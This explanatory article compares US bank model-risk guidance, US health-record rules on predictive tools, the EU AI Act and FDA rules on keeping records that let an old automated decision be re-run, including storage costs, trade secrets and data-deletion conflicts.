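For 15 years, the main US guidance on banks' models was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

SR 11-7 called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked. It also called for banks to control and log changes to a model's code so that others could audit them. The new guidance covers documentation in two sentences, which note that it helps with continuity and fixing problems. Its sections on development, validation and governance do not mention logging code changes.

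The inventory, a bank's list of its models, has also become narrower. SR 11-7 included recently retired models. The new guidance describes an inventory of models "under development or in use" and calls it common industry practice. An applicant's complaint will often concern a model the bank has since replaced, so a bank that followed only the new wording could have no entry for that model.

The guidance is also not enforceable. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, also withdraws a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

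The guidance defines a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". The loan classifier's probability of default is such an estimate, but the threshold that turns it into a decision is arguably outside the definition. The guidance explicitly excludes generative AI, so it does not cover the language model that sorts the bank's customer messages. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

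Regulation B, a separate and binding rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the recorded information used to evaluate them for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. These records give an auditor the input to re-run the model, but the auditor can't reproduce the decision without the model artefact and the threshold.

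### Predictive tools in US health records

US hospitals mostly use electronic record software certified under a federal programme. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, called source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known limits, its training data, its validation and its maintenance. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, also lists the release date and any revision dates.

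These duties will soon end under HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised on October 26, 2026. The rule removes the source attributes and a related duty to manage the tools' risks. Most of it takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, and the rest on January 1, 2027, according to the ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The final rule is otherwise milder than the proposal. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, whereas the law firm Reed Smith had counted 34 removals in the proposal.

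Reed Smith reports that ONC justified the proposed change partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Clinical utility is a poor test of information for investigators, though a reasonable one for information meant for doctors. Revision dates and a description of the training data would help an investigator work out which version of a sepsis model a published study had tested, even if no doctor had ever read them.

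The source attributes described the tool but did not include the artefact or its hash, and a revision date does not identify which model a hospital had trained on its own patients. Once the rule takes effect, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract with the supplier.

### The rules compared

The table shows what each set of rules expects an organisation to keep or describe. A dash means that there is no specific provision.

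| Rules | Code | Training data | Model artefact | Environment | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Design described | Described | Version described | Described | Reports kept for ten years |
| FDA quality rules and IEC 62304 | Archived | Handling described in the change plan | Archived with the software | Documented | Kept |
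| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| US health record software, before HTI-5 takes effect | – | Described | Release and revision dates | – | Described |
| US health record software, after HTI-5 takes effect | – | – | – | – | – |

The FDA entries depend on a voluntary standard, and SR 26-2 recommends adequate documentation in general terms. An organisation could satisfy any row except the FDA's and still be unable to re-run an old decision, because only the FDA row calls for keeping the artefact.

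### Storage, trade secrets and deletion

Storing the records for a small classifier is cheap. Suppose the bank retrains every month, handles a million applications a year and keeps everything for ten years. It would store 120 container images of 2 GB each, 120 training sets of 0.5 GB each and 10 million log entries of 2 KB each, or 240 + 60 + 20 = 320 GB. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, the full archive would cost $6.40 a month. The staff time to set up and check the records would cost far more.

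Estimates of regulatory costs are not enough to decide whether such records are worth keeping. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports large savings from the US health rule, but that figure includes savings from the whole rule, including the removal of 14 certification criteria.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. SR 26-2 acknowledges that suppliers may not give a bank the code, data or methods behind a model. A supplier can still provide the hash of each version, so the bank can tell when the model changes without learning how it works. In a court dispute, the judge can order the supplier to produce the model file, which the court can check against the hash. An auditor can also watch the supplier re-run a decision on its own machines. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives market surveillance authorities access to documentation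 and datasets where they need it. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

The duty to delete personal data conflicts most directly with retraining. The amended AI Act leaves in force the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it, and people can often have theirs erased. There are exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. A bank can fairly easily justify keeping an applicant's form while that applicant can still dispute the decision. It would have more trouble justifying keeping thousands of other people's records for ten years just to repeat an old training run exactly.

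The bank can avoid most of the conflict for the loan classifier by keeping the artefact instead, because its two parameters reveal nothing about any one person. Some other classifiers, such as nearest-neighbour models, contain the training cases, so keeping the artefact would mean keeping personal data.

Deletion can also break a chained decision log. If the log contains the applicant's form, erasing the form changes the entry and every later chain value. The bank can store the forms separately and put only a hash of each one in the log. It should add a long random number to each form before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess likely incomes and debts, hash the guesses and look for a match. The bank can then erase a form by deleting it and its random number, without changing the log.

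The conflict is greatest for fairness tests, which may require sensitive information such as ethnicity or health. Article 4a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in 2026, allows organisations to use such data to detect and correct bias if they have no other way to do so. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. After that, an auditor cannot repeat the test. The bank can keep the totals for each group, the definition of the metric and the hash of the tested model, since these need not identify anyone. But each retrained version needs a new test, so the bank may have to collect the sensitive data again.
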